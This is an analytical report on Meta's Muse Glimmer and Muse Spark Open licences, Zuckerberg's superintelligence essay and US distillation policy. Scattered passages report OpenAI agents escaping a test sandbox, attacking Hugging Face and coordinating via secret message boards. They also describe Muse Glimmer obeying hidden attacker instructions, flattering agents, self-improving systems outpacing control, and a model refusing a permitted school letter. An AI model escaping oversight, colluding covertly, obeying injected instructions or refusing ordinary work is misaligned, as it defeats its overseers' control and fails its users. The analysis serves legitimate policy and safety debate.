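Under the same policy, Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released can process images, so the exclusion covers the whole generation. A company in Lyon may not download and adapt Llama 4, but its staff may use an American product that contains it.

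Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property loses the Llama 3.2 licence. For example, a newspaper that used Llama to sort its archive would have to stop using the model if it sued Meta for training Llama on its articles.

### Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer is released under the Apache License 2.0, which the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004 for ordinary software. The licence has no user threshold and no list of forbidden uses, so anyone may run the model for any purpose, alter it, pass it on and charge for it. Meta could choose a stricter licence for the next version, but it can't revoke the permission it has given for Muse Glimmer.

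The main duties apply to people who pass on copies. They must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark any files they have changed. A company that keeps the model on its own server and sells access to it isn't passing on copies, so it doesn't have to mention Meta. It can't market its service under Meta's trademarks, but it can use them to describe where the model came from.

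Apache 2.0 also includes a patent licence. Permission to copy a program doesn't cover patents on the methods it uses, so if Meta held a patent on part of Muse Glimmer's design, it could otherwise give the model away and later demand fees from everyone who ran it. Apache 2.0 prevents this for any Meta patent that people can't avoid infringing when they use the model as released, but it doesn't protect them from other companies' patents.

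A user who sues, claiming that Muse Glimmer infringes a patent, loses this patent licence. A copyright lawsuit doesn't end the licence, so the newspaper could sue Meta over its articles and keep using Muse Glimmer to sort its archive.

Meta's download page also refers developers to a usage policy. Baseten, a hosting company, says the right to use Muse Glimmer is subject to both the licence and the policy. But Meta mentions the policy next to its advice on safety testing and guardrails, and states separately that it releases all the files under Apache 2.0. In the Llama licence, by contrast, Meta expressly made the use policy part of the agreement.

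The policy for Muse Glimmer is therefore probably only advice for people who haven't separately agreed to it. So is Meta's statement that under-18s aren't meant to download the model. Hosting companies can still write such rules into their own contracts, so their customers may have less freedom than people who run the model at home.

### The Muse Model License

In its October announcement, Meta says only that the new licence has "limited commercial terms" and that many developers can use Muse Spark Open for free. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives more detail. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or ship it inside their own software. A company needs a separate agreement with Meta if it sells the model as a hosted service and has grossed more than $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark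 Open", and Meta forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month across the company's entire business, or $240 million a year, which is 12 times Riley's figure. Riley's version is probably right, because it reads more like the wording of a contract. Lambert may have confused the licence with the one for Kimi K2, an earlier Chinese model, which sets a threshold of $20 million a month. Still, a hosting company with yearly revenue between $20 million and $240 million shouldn't rely on either account.

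If the threshold covers a company's whole revenue, as Lambert believes, a cloud provider with $1 billion in sales would need Meta's agreement before earning anything from Muse Spark Open. Lambert says other developers of open models have adopted similar terms to get a share of what hosting companies earn. The terms also fit Zuckerberg's worry in 2025 about helping competitors, since hosting companies compete with Meta's own paid service. The larger hosts that Meta listed on the first day presumably have such agreements and may pass some of the cost on to their customers.

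The licence is much more generous to a bank that runs the model on its own machines, because it permits internal research and applications. A hospital could probably use the model to draft discharge letters too. Some countries classify hospitals as critical infrastructure, but drafting letters is very different from running ventilators. An electricity company that wanted an agent to control its substations would need another model, such as Muse Glimmer.

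Lambert says the conditions also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, which makes it unclear whether developers can safely use it to produce training data. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence, because almost nobody displayed the labels that earlier licences required. Lambert also thinks Meta will pursue only egregious violations.

That may well be right. No court has ruled on the licence, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer, not a person, produces them. But a start-up that hopes to sell itself to a larger company can't count on Meta's leniency, because the buyer's lawyers will read the licence before the sale. Lambert considers complex licences an unnecessary risk for companies trying to win developers back.

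### One company under all three licences

The table considers a hypothetical software company in Lyon with yearly revenue of $30 million. The company fine-tunes a model on contracts and sells law firms subscription access to it. It then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one that lawyers can download and run on their laptops. For Llama, the table assumes a text-only model from version 3.2, because the company couldn't legally adapt Llama 4.

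| Step | Llama 3.2 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sell access to it | Allowed with the label, a copy of the licence and a name that begins with "Llama" | Allowed | Allowed with the label, but may need a separate agreement |
| Train a smaller model on its outputs and distribute that | Allowed if the name begins with "Llama" | Allowed | Unclear |

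The company's revenue is above the threshold that Riley reports for Muse Spark Open and below the one that Lambert reports. Even if Riley is right, whether the use is free depends on what the company sells. If law firms send their own prompts directly to the model, the company is selling a hosted model. If they press a button that highlights unusual clauses, the product looks more like software with a model inside, which is free. Many products do both, so the company would be wise to ask Meta before it launches.

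Muse Glimmer is the easiest choice for the last step because its Apache 2.0 licence places no conditions on outputs, and Meta lists generating training data for other models among the intended uses. The company therefore has Meta's approval for the kind of distillation that makers of closed models want to stop.

The company could also use both Muse models, serving its subscribers with Muse Spark Open and training the laptop model only on answers from Muse Glimmer. The laptop model would probably be worse, but the company could give it any name and sell it without a label.

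### Is Muse Glimmer open source?

Hugging Face calls Muse Glimmer open source in the title of its launch post, and the model's Apache 2.0 licence is a good reason to do so. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the best-known definition of open-source software since 1998, has approved Apache 2.0. Under that definition, a licence can't discriminate against groups of people or kinds of use. The Llama licences discriminate against both, and the Muse Model License discriminates against at least the second.

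Lambert calls Muse Spark Open "extremely not open-source" by the standards of the software world because of its use policy. Meta's announcement calls it an "open-weight" model, but Meta's PyTorch team described it on the same day as "a top open source choice for safety".

In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which requires more than a licence. The developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep the data itself private, but must describe all of it, explain how it was selected and filtered, and list the parts that others can download or buy.

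Muse Glimmer doesn't meet this definition because Meta has disclosed far too little about most of its training data. The synthetic mailboxes are an exception, but they are only a small part of what another lab would need.

The disagreement is mainly about what the "source" of a model is. Programmers need a program's source code because it is the easiest form to change, and Apache 2.0 defines source as the "preferred form for making modifications". People who consider the licence sufficient can argue that, for a model, this form is the weights. Developers who adapt a model nearly always start from its weights, as Meta did for Muse Spark Open.

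They also argue that much training data is private or belongs to other people, and that a developer who lists it in detail may invite lawsuits. When the OSI published its definition, Meta objected that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions didn't fit such complex systems.

The argument for the OSI's definition is strongest when a model makes a mistake. Suppose the hospital discovers that Muse Glimmer recommends an outdated dose of a drug. The hospital can retrain the model on the correct dose, but it can't find out whether the model learned the old one from a study that has since been withdrawn, or what else the model learned from that study. With open-source software, the hospital could trace a mistake like this to a line of code.

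Some free-software campaigners think the OSI is too lenient, since developers can satisfy its definition without publishing their training data. The definition is still demanding, but the OSI named Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as models that passed.

The OSI has the better argument about the term "open source", because people expect to be able to study open-source software as well as use it. But for the company in Lyon, the licence matters far more than the data. Muse Glimmer is most accurately described as an open-weight model with an open-source licence, while Muse Spark Open is only open-weight.

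The EU's AI Act exempts models that qualify as open source from some of its documentation duties. But Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption ends "exactly where frontier models start". The law presumes that a model belongs to this more dangerous class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Muse Glimmer's own pre-training probably took less than a third of that.

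This EU exemption depends mainly on the licence and on whether the weights are public, so Muse Glimmer probably qualifies. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, whatever its size, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses.

Even developers of exempt models have to publish a summary of their training data, though it can be much less detailed than the OSI wants. In July 2026, AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) assessed Meta's summary for the first Muse Spark. On the criteria for the document as a whole, the summary scored 72% for transparency but only 48% for usefulness.

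## What is Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone superintelligence, and does it hold?

Zuckerberg argues that superintelligence will be safest if everyone has it, because people with competing interests will keep one another in check. He makes a good case against letting one company or government control it, but a much weaker one that wide access would keep people safe, especially from engineered diseases and AI that escapes human control. His plan would also make Meta very powerful, because it would supply billions of people's AI agents.

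### The three principles

Zuckerberg published a short version of the argument in the Wall Street Journal in late July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In Meta's August essay, he bases the full version on three principles:

- Individual empowerment is the source of prosperity. Zuckerberg writes that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, and mentions the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly.
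- Invention is the main purpose of superintelligence. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, but an agent could go on inventing things for them, such as a drug for a sick relative.
- Balance of power is the basis of safety. No person, company, government or AI system should have far more superintelligence than everyone else.

The software developer Daly complains in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Zuckerberg uses the word "superintelligence" more than fifty times without defining it. Daly also points out that two of Zuckerberg's examples, planning recipes and monitoring sleep, don't require superhuman intelligence. These objections weaken Zuckerberg's essay as a forecast. They weaken its safety argument less, because that argument applies to any AI that gives its owner a large advantage over other people.

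### Would invention protect jobs?

Zuckerberg expects employment to hold steady, and perhaps grow, if AI expands what people can do faster than it automates what they do now. His most interesting reason is that computing power will always be limited. Suppose an hour of computing time could be used either for bookkeeping worth $30 or for designing a product worth $200. Its owner would use it for the product, and the bookkeeper would keep her job even though the AI could do it.

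This works only while compute is scarce. If companies build so many data centres that the same hour costs $3, there will be enough for both uses, and the bookkeeper will have to compete with that price. Meta told investors to expect capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion this year, according to Daly, so it is helping to remove the scarcity that Zuckerberg's argument depends on.

Daly also objects that nobody can separate invention from automation, because the model that helps a worker create something can also help her employer replace her. Zuckerberg answers that companies may shrink but there will be more of them. The evidence so far supports neither side strongly. A 2026 review by the International Labour Organization, which Daly cites, found little job loss, but also no measurable rise in output, earnings or employment from the time people reported saving with AI.

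Even if Zuckerberg is right in the long run, people could have a hard time until then. He suggests that personal agents will teach them new skills. But *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, a mostly sympathetic critique from Serious Insights, notes that learning a skill doesn't create demand for it, and that automation may remove the junior jobs in which people gain experience.

### The argument for safety

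Zuckerberg doesn't set out his main argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People have conflicting values and interests.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some of them over others, so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, which leads to good outcomes.
4. They can do this only if nobody has far more superintelligence than the rest.
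5. The safest course is therefore to give superintelligence to everyone.

In the first two steps, Zuckerberg is replying to people who hope that a careful lab could build one superintelligence to look after humanity. In July, he called it "literally impossible" for such a system to be aligned with everyone at once (quoted in Knapp, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*).

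Many people are also worried about concentration. *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (Battelle, 2026) compares Zuckerberg's position to those of Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp, who had recently warned about the growing power of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three run companies that compete with those labs or depend on them, but some of Zuckerberg's critics share the worry. *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026), a Tech Policy Press article, argues that a single central superintelligence would make authoritarian control far easier.

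Zuckerberg's stronger argument against a single superintelligence is that people who relied on an absolute ruler to be benevolent have usually regretted it. His argument from conflicting values is weaker. A judge in a dispute over a garden fence has to disappoint one of the neighbours, but that doesn't make the judge dangerous. A single superintelligence could likewise take sides on many questions and still avoid everything that nearly all people consider terrible.

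Rejecting one central superintelligence also doesn't mean everyone must have their own. Daly calls this a false choice and lists other options, including independent audits, liability for harm and rules for high-risk uses. Aviation works this way, with many competing airlines rather than one government owner or a passenger jet for every citizen.

Zuckerberg's case also leaves open whether people can control the AI at all. Giving more people an agent doesn't empower them if it doesn't do what they want. In *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a Platformer columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power over AI, when labs can't yet reliably control their own systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, asked the US government for a framework to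 slow development.

### Do rivals keep one another in check?

Zuckerberg compares his balance of power to democratic government and the market, but neither works through competition alone. Serious Insights points out that people designed democratic checks, with constitutions, courts and enforceable rights, and that markets also depend on rules. Without these, rivals may collude or start an arms race. A Platformer column makes the same point with the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family's monopoly on dragons keeps a brutal peace until the family splits and fights a civil war with dragons on both sides.

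Some problems also get worse when each person becomes better at pursuing their own interests. Suppose 100 fishermen share a bay, and each has an agent that finds fish twice as well as he could. Each fisherman is more capable, but the fish run out sooner. They need a catch limit that binds them all. Brandtzaeg makes this argument about climate change, pandemics and war, which he thinks people can solve only together. Agents could help the fishermen negotiate a limit, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

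### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg illustrates his argument with a thought experiment about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money.

Daly replies that two AI agents could file endless motions and demands for documents against each other, and the side with more money would still win. For example, a tenant suing her landlord over a broken boiler might use the same model as he does, but he could pay for 100 times as much compute. His agent could then study every similar judgment of the past 50 years and prepare an answer to each argument she might make, while hers could study only the best-known cases.

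This is a problem for Meta's own plans. Zuckerberg promises a free version for everyone and an auction for people who want more compute, which he says will direct it to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". But people's bids depend on how much money they have as well as how much they value the result. If the tenant bids her last $50 and the landlord bids $500 that he will hardly miss, he gets the compute. Daly adds that compute can't be both scarce enough to auction and so abundant that inequality stops mattering.

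Zuckerberg's own argument about crime depends on unequal compute. He expects the police and armed forces to stay ahead of criminals because, with more compute, they can get more intelligence out of the same models. By the same reasoning, a large company would stay ahead of its customers.

The tenant may still be better off with an AI agent than she is now. Many tenants have no lawyer, and a free agent that can apply the law and track deadlines could help them win a simple case however much the landlord spends. Zuckerberg's claim is therefore most plausible for small, clear disputes. Money would probably matter as much as ever in long, complicated ones.

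Some people wouldn't even get the free agent. Austin (2026), in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, notes that 22% of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access. Muse Glimmer works offline, but few of these people could afford the computer it needs.

### Attack and defence

Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the owners of computer systems would use theirs to find and fix weaknesses.

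Critics reply that a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one weakness. This is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because both sides are looking for the same flaws and a flaw that the defender has fixed is no use to the attacker. Suppose a hospital's software has 1,000 flaws and the hospital fixes 99% of them. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each of the ten that remain, the chance of finding at least one is:

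1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If the hospital fixes only 90%, 100 flaws remain and the chance is 63%. So defenders can win, but only if they fix nearly all the flaws. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which would leave attackers little to find. The danger is greatest before then, especially for organisations that install updates late. Zuckerberg anticipates this and wants labs to help the government secure critical systems early.

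Zuckerberg's best example is Hugging Face, which used open models to patch vulnerabilities after an attack. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, likewise told Chan and Ortutay that shared access to open-source AI helps protect voting and benefits systems from hackers. But according to Platformer, Hugging Face's attacker was an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test environment. The wide distribution of open models did not stop that agent from getting out.

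Biology is the hardest case for Zuckerberg's argument because protecting people from a disease takes longer than fixing software. A software company can send a repair to every customer within hours. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread.

Wide distribution also makes safety depend on the worst users instead of the average ones. If one person in ten million wanted to start an epidemic, a service with two billion users would have 200 of them. The other users' agents wouldn't necessarily deter them, since some attackers don't care whether they survive. Scientists have already used AI to engineer new viruses, though these pose no threat to humans.

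Zuckerberg writes that there are few precedents for judging this risk, that biological attacks lack the financial motive of hacking, and that governments could control dangerous materials more easily than knowledge. The last point is good because knowledge is harmless without the materials and equipment to use it. Labs can also keep their agents from helping with such attacks, though this is much less reliable for open-weight models.

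But Zuckerberg also proposes to adjust the strategy once harmful examples appear. Daly considers this a terrible standard for rare but catastrophic events, and the columnist at Platformer objects that he has no answer to a harm that people can't learn from and fix afterwards. They are right, because society can survive many hacks and improve after each one, but the first engineered pandemic might kill millions of people.

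### Agents that share their users' goals

Alignment usually means making an AI system do what people want and avoid serious harm. Zuckerberg thinks most labs use alignment to enforce their own values. He says one leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He wants agents to share the goals of the person they work for, within "important legal and safety boundaries".

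The complaint about the letter is reasonable, since a school should decide its own testing policy. Other goals are more troubling. Austin, who was Meta's vice president of civil rights until 2025, asks what happens when a user values bullying or wants help to oppress a community. Zuckerberg can reply that the boundaries are meant to prevent this, but Meta draws them for a hosted agent. Its values therefore still matter, although it might impose fewer of them than its rivals do.

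Zuckerberg then argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Daly calls this circular and answers that billions of people also used Facebook. The argument isn't strictly circular. Its conclusion follows if people adopt only agents that really serve their interests, but that assumption is probably false.

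One reason is that people know whether they like an agent's advice long before they find out whether it was good. Suppose a man asks two agents whether to put his savings into a café. One warns him that the rent is too high, and the other praises his plan. He may well keep the second, and the café might take two years to fail. If millions of people choose the same way, flattering agents will dominate the market.

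Users also can't see everything an agent does. In Meta's tests, Muse Glimmer usually finished the user's task even when it also obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction. Austin worries about a subtler version, in which advertisers pay to have an assistant steer people towards their products.

Even an agent that people rightly like may not be good for them in the long run. Brandtzaeg cites research that links heavier chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. But it does show that heavy use is poor evidence that a product serves its users well.

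Adoption by billions of users would expose many ordinary faults, such as an agent that books the wrong flights, and a company that ignored them would lose customers. But it would be much less likely to expose a fault that appears only rarely, or only once agents have more power than they have today.

### Who supplies the agents?

If Meta supplied agents to two billion people, a single update could change every agent's recommendations overnight. Many of Zuckerberg's critics, including several who share his aims, consider this the central flaw in his plan. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) adds in its full headline that he is the last person anyone should trust to deliver it. Lane supports open-source AI but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta-designed systems, even fully open ones. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has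 argued for decentralised AI for decades, called the plan "home ownership in a company town" (quoted in Shimabukuro, 2026).

Meta is already one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's compute, according to Yank-Jacobs (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*. Two researchers writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compare the promise of AI for everyone to Zuckerberg's 2015 defence of subsidised Facebook access in developing countries. They think the subsidised access mainly benefited Facebook. In Myanmar, UN investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech.

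Reliance on a few suppliers also weakens the idea that agents will check one another. Two billion copies of one model share the same faults, so they aren't independent judges. They might even cooperate. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and created new ones after OpenAI deleted the first.

Zuckerberg partly anticipates this objection. He writes that the balance would be stronger with several leading labs whose models have different values, and he warns against labs that train powerful models and keep them to themselves. Open weights also partly answer the objection, because people could use their own copy of Muse Glimmer, which Meta can't change, to check what Meta's hosted agent tells them. But Meta's most capable model is still closed.

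Zuckerberg doesn't offer users an easy way to switch from Meta's agent to another company's. An agent that has managed someone's health and finances for ten years will have information about them that a new one would take years to gather. Serious Insights therefore says people should be able to take their agent's memory to another company, much as they can often keep their phone number when they change networks. This would give users some power over Meta, which free access doesn't.

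### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg raises a problem for his own argument when he discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and uses its new abilities to improve further. He thinks a lab that doesn't let its AI direct a lot of compute towards self-improvement will fall behind, but a system that improves itself might become more powerful than everyone else combined.

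He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same hardware. If it runs on a share s of the world's compute, it overtakes everyone else when:

100 × s > 1 − s

That happens when s is just under 1%. He proposes that Meta, other leading labs and cloud companies build so much compute that they can use enough for self-improvement to stay competitive and still devote the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

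Whether this works depends on how quickly improvements spread. Suppose people direct 90% of the compute, the self-improving system has the other 10%, and the system finds a way to make compute 100 times as effective. If everyone gets the improvement at once, people keep 90% of the effective intelligence. If only the system has it, the system's share rises from 10% to about 92%. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, but that may be too slow. If the system doubled its efficiency every two weeks, an eight-week delay would put it 16 times ahead, and its 10% of the compute would outweigh everyone else's 90%.

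The plan also requires restraint from companies that, as Zuckerberg describes them, would fall behind if they showed it. Each lab would gain by moving a little more compute from its customers to self-improvement. He proposes that labs watch their systems' objectives and "coordinate and adjust" if they notice harmful behaviour, but competition tends to prevent coordination. In September, three of his rivals, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, called for a more measured pace of development. Zuckerberg didn't join them and argued that markets already give companies good reasons to keep their products under control, according to Yank-Jacobs. That argument is hard to reconcile with the dilemma in his essay, where competition pushes labs to give up control.

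Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers no mechanism, probability or timeline for the 100-fold gain. These missing details matter less than Daly suggests, because it can be sensible to prepare for a danger without knowing when it will arrive. Daly also objects that Zuckerberg's solution gives a few companies overwhelming compute, which is what Zuckerberg set out to avoid. This objection is serious. Zuckerberg can answer that several companies are better than one and that their customers would direct most of the compute, but the customers would have to trust the companies to keep letting them direct it.

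### Who still makes the decisions?

The same pressure could affect ordinary businesses. Suppose two online shops use agents to set prices and order stock. One owner takes an hour to approve each decision, while the other lets the agent act immediately. If the agents are good, the second shop will sell more, and the first owner will have to stop checking or close. If the first owner stops checking, both owners will still formally direct their agents but make few of the decisions.

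Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute fears something like this on a much larger scale. He told Chan and Ortutay that Meta's path is one of "human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants controllable AI tools instead. Zuckerberg might reply that the owners have gained free time and can still change their agents' goals, much as shareholders can replace a manager. That is fair as long as the owners understand their agents' work well enough to notice when something is wrong, but an owner who hasn't set a price for five years may no longer recognize a good one.

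Zuckerberg recognises that labs face this pressure but doesn't discuss how it affects everyone else. His remedy, giving each person a better agent, would increase the pressure, because each improvement makes waiting for a human a greater disadvantage. A law could require a person to approve certain decisions, such as dismissing an employee or refusing a loan, so that no company would lose customers to a rival by keeping people involved.

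## What did Zuckerberg ask of Washington?

Zuckerberg asked the US government to loosen the rules for American AI developers and to keep restricting China's access to chips. By early December 2026, US policy was close to his wishes on chips and foreign open models but was moving against them on distillation.

His requests are scattered through the August essay from Meta. The main ones are:

- Training data: reduce the "additional friction" that American developers face and foreign ones, he says, don't.
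- Distillation: protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".
- Foreign models: don't restrict Americans' access to open models from other countries.
- Chips: keep the export controls that slow foreign labs.
- Construction: make it quicker to build power plants and data centres.
- Model reviews: take early copies of new models, and engineers to help use them, instead of imposing a fixed review period before release.

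Nearly all of these would help Meta. It spends so heavily on data centres that it would benefit greatly from faster construction. TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026), an AFP report, notes that flexible rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

The request about foreign models is more surprising, because a ban would remove Muse Glimmer's strongest competitors from the American market. But Meta may fear that a ban on Chinese open models would lead to rules for all open models. Nearly 200 US start-ups have also asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

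Zuckerberg supports the request for faster construction with a claim that is almost certainly wrong. He writes that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity online every other week, which would be more than 26 gigawatts a year. China's nuclear fleet, built over more than three decades, had only about 60 gigawatts of capacity in the mid-2020s. China does add generating capacity far faster than the US, but most of it is solar and wind.

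### Early access instead of a waiting period

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before their release, but his administration missed its 1 August deadline for the details, according to TechCentral.ie. Zuckerberg proposes instead that labs give the government checkpoints from a model's training. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

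Suppose a lab finishes a model in June. With a 30-day review, the public gets it in July. If the government instead receives a checkpoint in March, its engineers can spend three months using it to look for flaws in the software that runs the power grid, without delaying the release. This is a sensible way to prepare defences.

Testing an unfinished model is a weaker safety check because the model lacks skills it will gain later. Muse Glimmer learned much of its tool use after pre-training, so a checkpoint taken before then might fail at a hacking task that the finished model could do. Zuckerberg accepts that labs should sometimes take more time over new risks if America is far enough ahead, but he doesn't propose letting the government require it.

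A review before release is most valuable for open weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Yet the administration told developers in early August that it wouldn't put open-weight models through the voluntary tests, according to two sources cited by Geo News. Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open would therefore get even lighter treatment than Zuckerberg requested.

### Whose model, and how did they get in?

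The dispute over distillation is about training on a competitor's model without permission. Zuckerberg complains that some people "have tried to frame distillation as harmful", but hardly anyone objects to the technique itself.

| What a developer trains on | Example | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Its own model | Meta trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark | None |
| An open model whose licence allows it | A start-up trains on Muse Glimmer's answers | None |
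| A rival's closed model, through an ordinary account | A lab buys a subscription and trains on the answers | Breaks the rival's terms |
| A rival's closed model, through false accounts | A lab that the rival has blocked returns under other names | Breaks the terms and may break anti-hacking law |

People often confuse these cases. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, a student article (Hansen, 2026), defines distillation as something companies do with false accounts. By that definition, Meta didn't distil Muse Spark.

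Anthropic itself makes this distinction in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says labs routinely distil their own models. But it accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, a model Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

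Each account averaged about 700 exchanges, few enough for the account to look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic says it found the pattern by comparing payment methods, timing and technical data across accounts. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

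OpenAI had complained to Congress earlier the same month, in a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI took up these complaints on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. For example, they said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

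The agencies also call distillation a legitimate technique, but they believe it is the core of these companies' strategy. They advise American labs to share intelligence and to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm innocent customers. A school board that sends 50,000 similar essays for marking might look like a distiller, and it wouldn't know that the answers it received had become worse.

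Some details in the advisory are wrong or irrelevant. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them for later versions. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot exploited, but OpenAI released that model under Apache 2.0, the same licence Muse Glimmer uses, so Moonshot was free to learn from it. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the list.

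Sources also disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), the legal scholar Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, yet makes some of China's most powerful models.

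The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much distillation helped, though. AsiaOne reports that researchers in Shanghai improved one of Alibaba's models with just 10,750 examples, made from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. By that standard, 150,000 well-chosen exchanges is a lot. DeepSeek may also have relied more on OpenAI's models than on Claude. Distillation probably helped these companies considerably, but no public evidence shows how far they would have got without it.

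### China's defence

China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations were groundless, called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. According to Chen and Li, the ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. But the ministry largely avoids the complaint about false accounts. An American start-up that downloads an open Qwen model and trains on its answers is using something Alibaba gave away, whereas Anthropic had tried to keep its Chinese rivals out.

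Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private talks with US officials in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

### What the law says about distillation

Copyright gives the labs little help. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that it protects expression, not how a system behaves. In the US, it also covers only work with enough human authorship, so if Claude writes a sorting program from a short prompt, probably nobody owns the copyright. The US Copyright Office confirmed in January 2025 that prompts alone generally aren't enough. It also rejected calls to change the law in response to foreign distillation, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

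A lab could argue instead that its model's abilities are a trade secret. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* presents the best version of this argument, which is that the lab spent billions on what the model has learned and offers only controlled access to it. But it is hard to call an answer secret when any customer can get one like it, and US law allows people to work out a trade secret by studying a product they obtained honestly.

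Contract law fits better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a reseller opened the accounts, the lab that trained on the answers may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Even if it had, an American judgment would be hard to enforce in China.

The remaining option is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, merely breaking a website's terms usually doesn't violate the act. Sokhansanj thinks a company that returns under false names after being cut off is at much greater risk, and wants the government to target that conduct without treating distillation itself as theft. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) expresses less confidence that existing laws can cope with campaigns of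 this size.

If Meta trained on Claude's answers, Anthropic could easily sue it in California and would probably have a good contract claim, while DeepSeek has much less to fear. The strongest argument for Zuckerberg's request is that the current rules mainly restrain the companies that follow them.

### Can you learn from anything you can observe?

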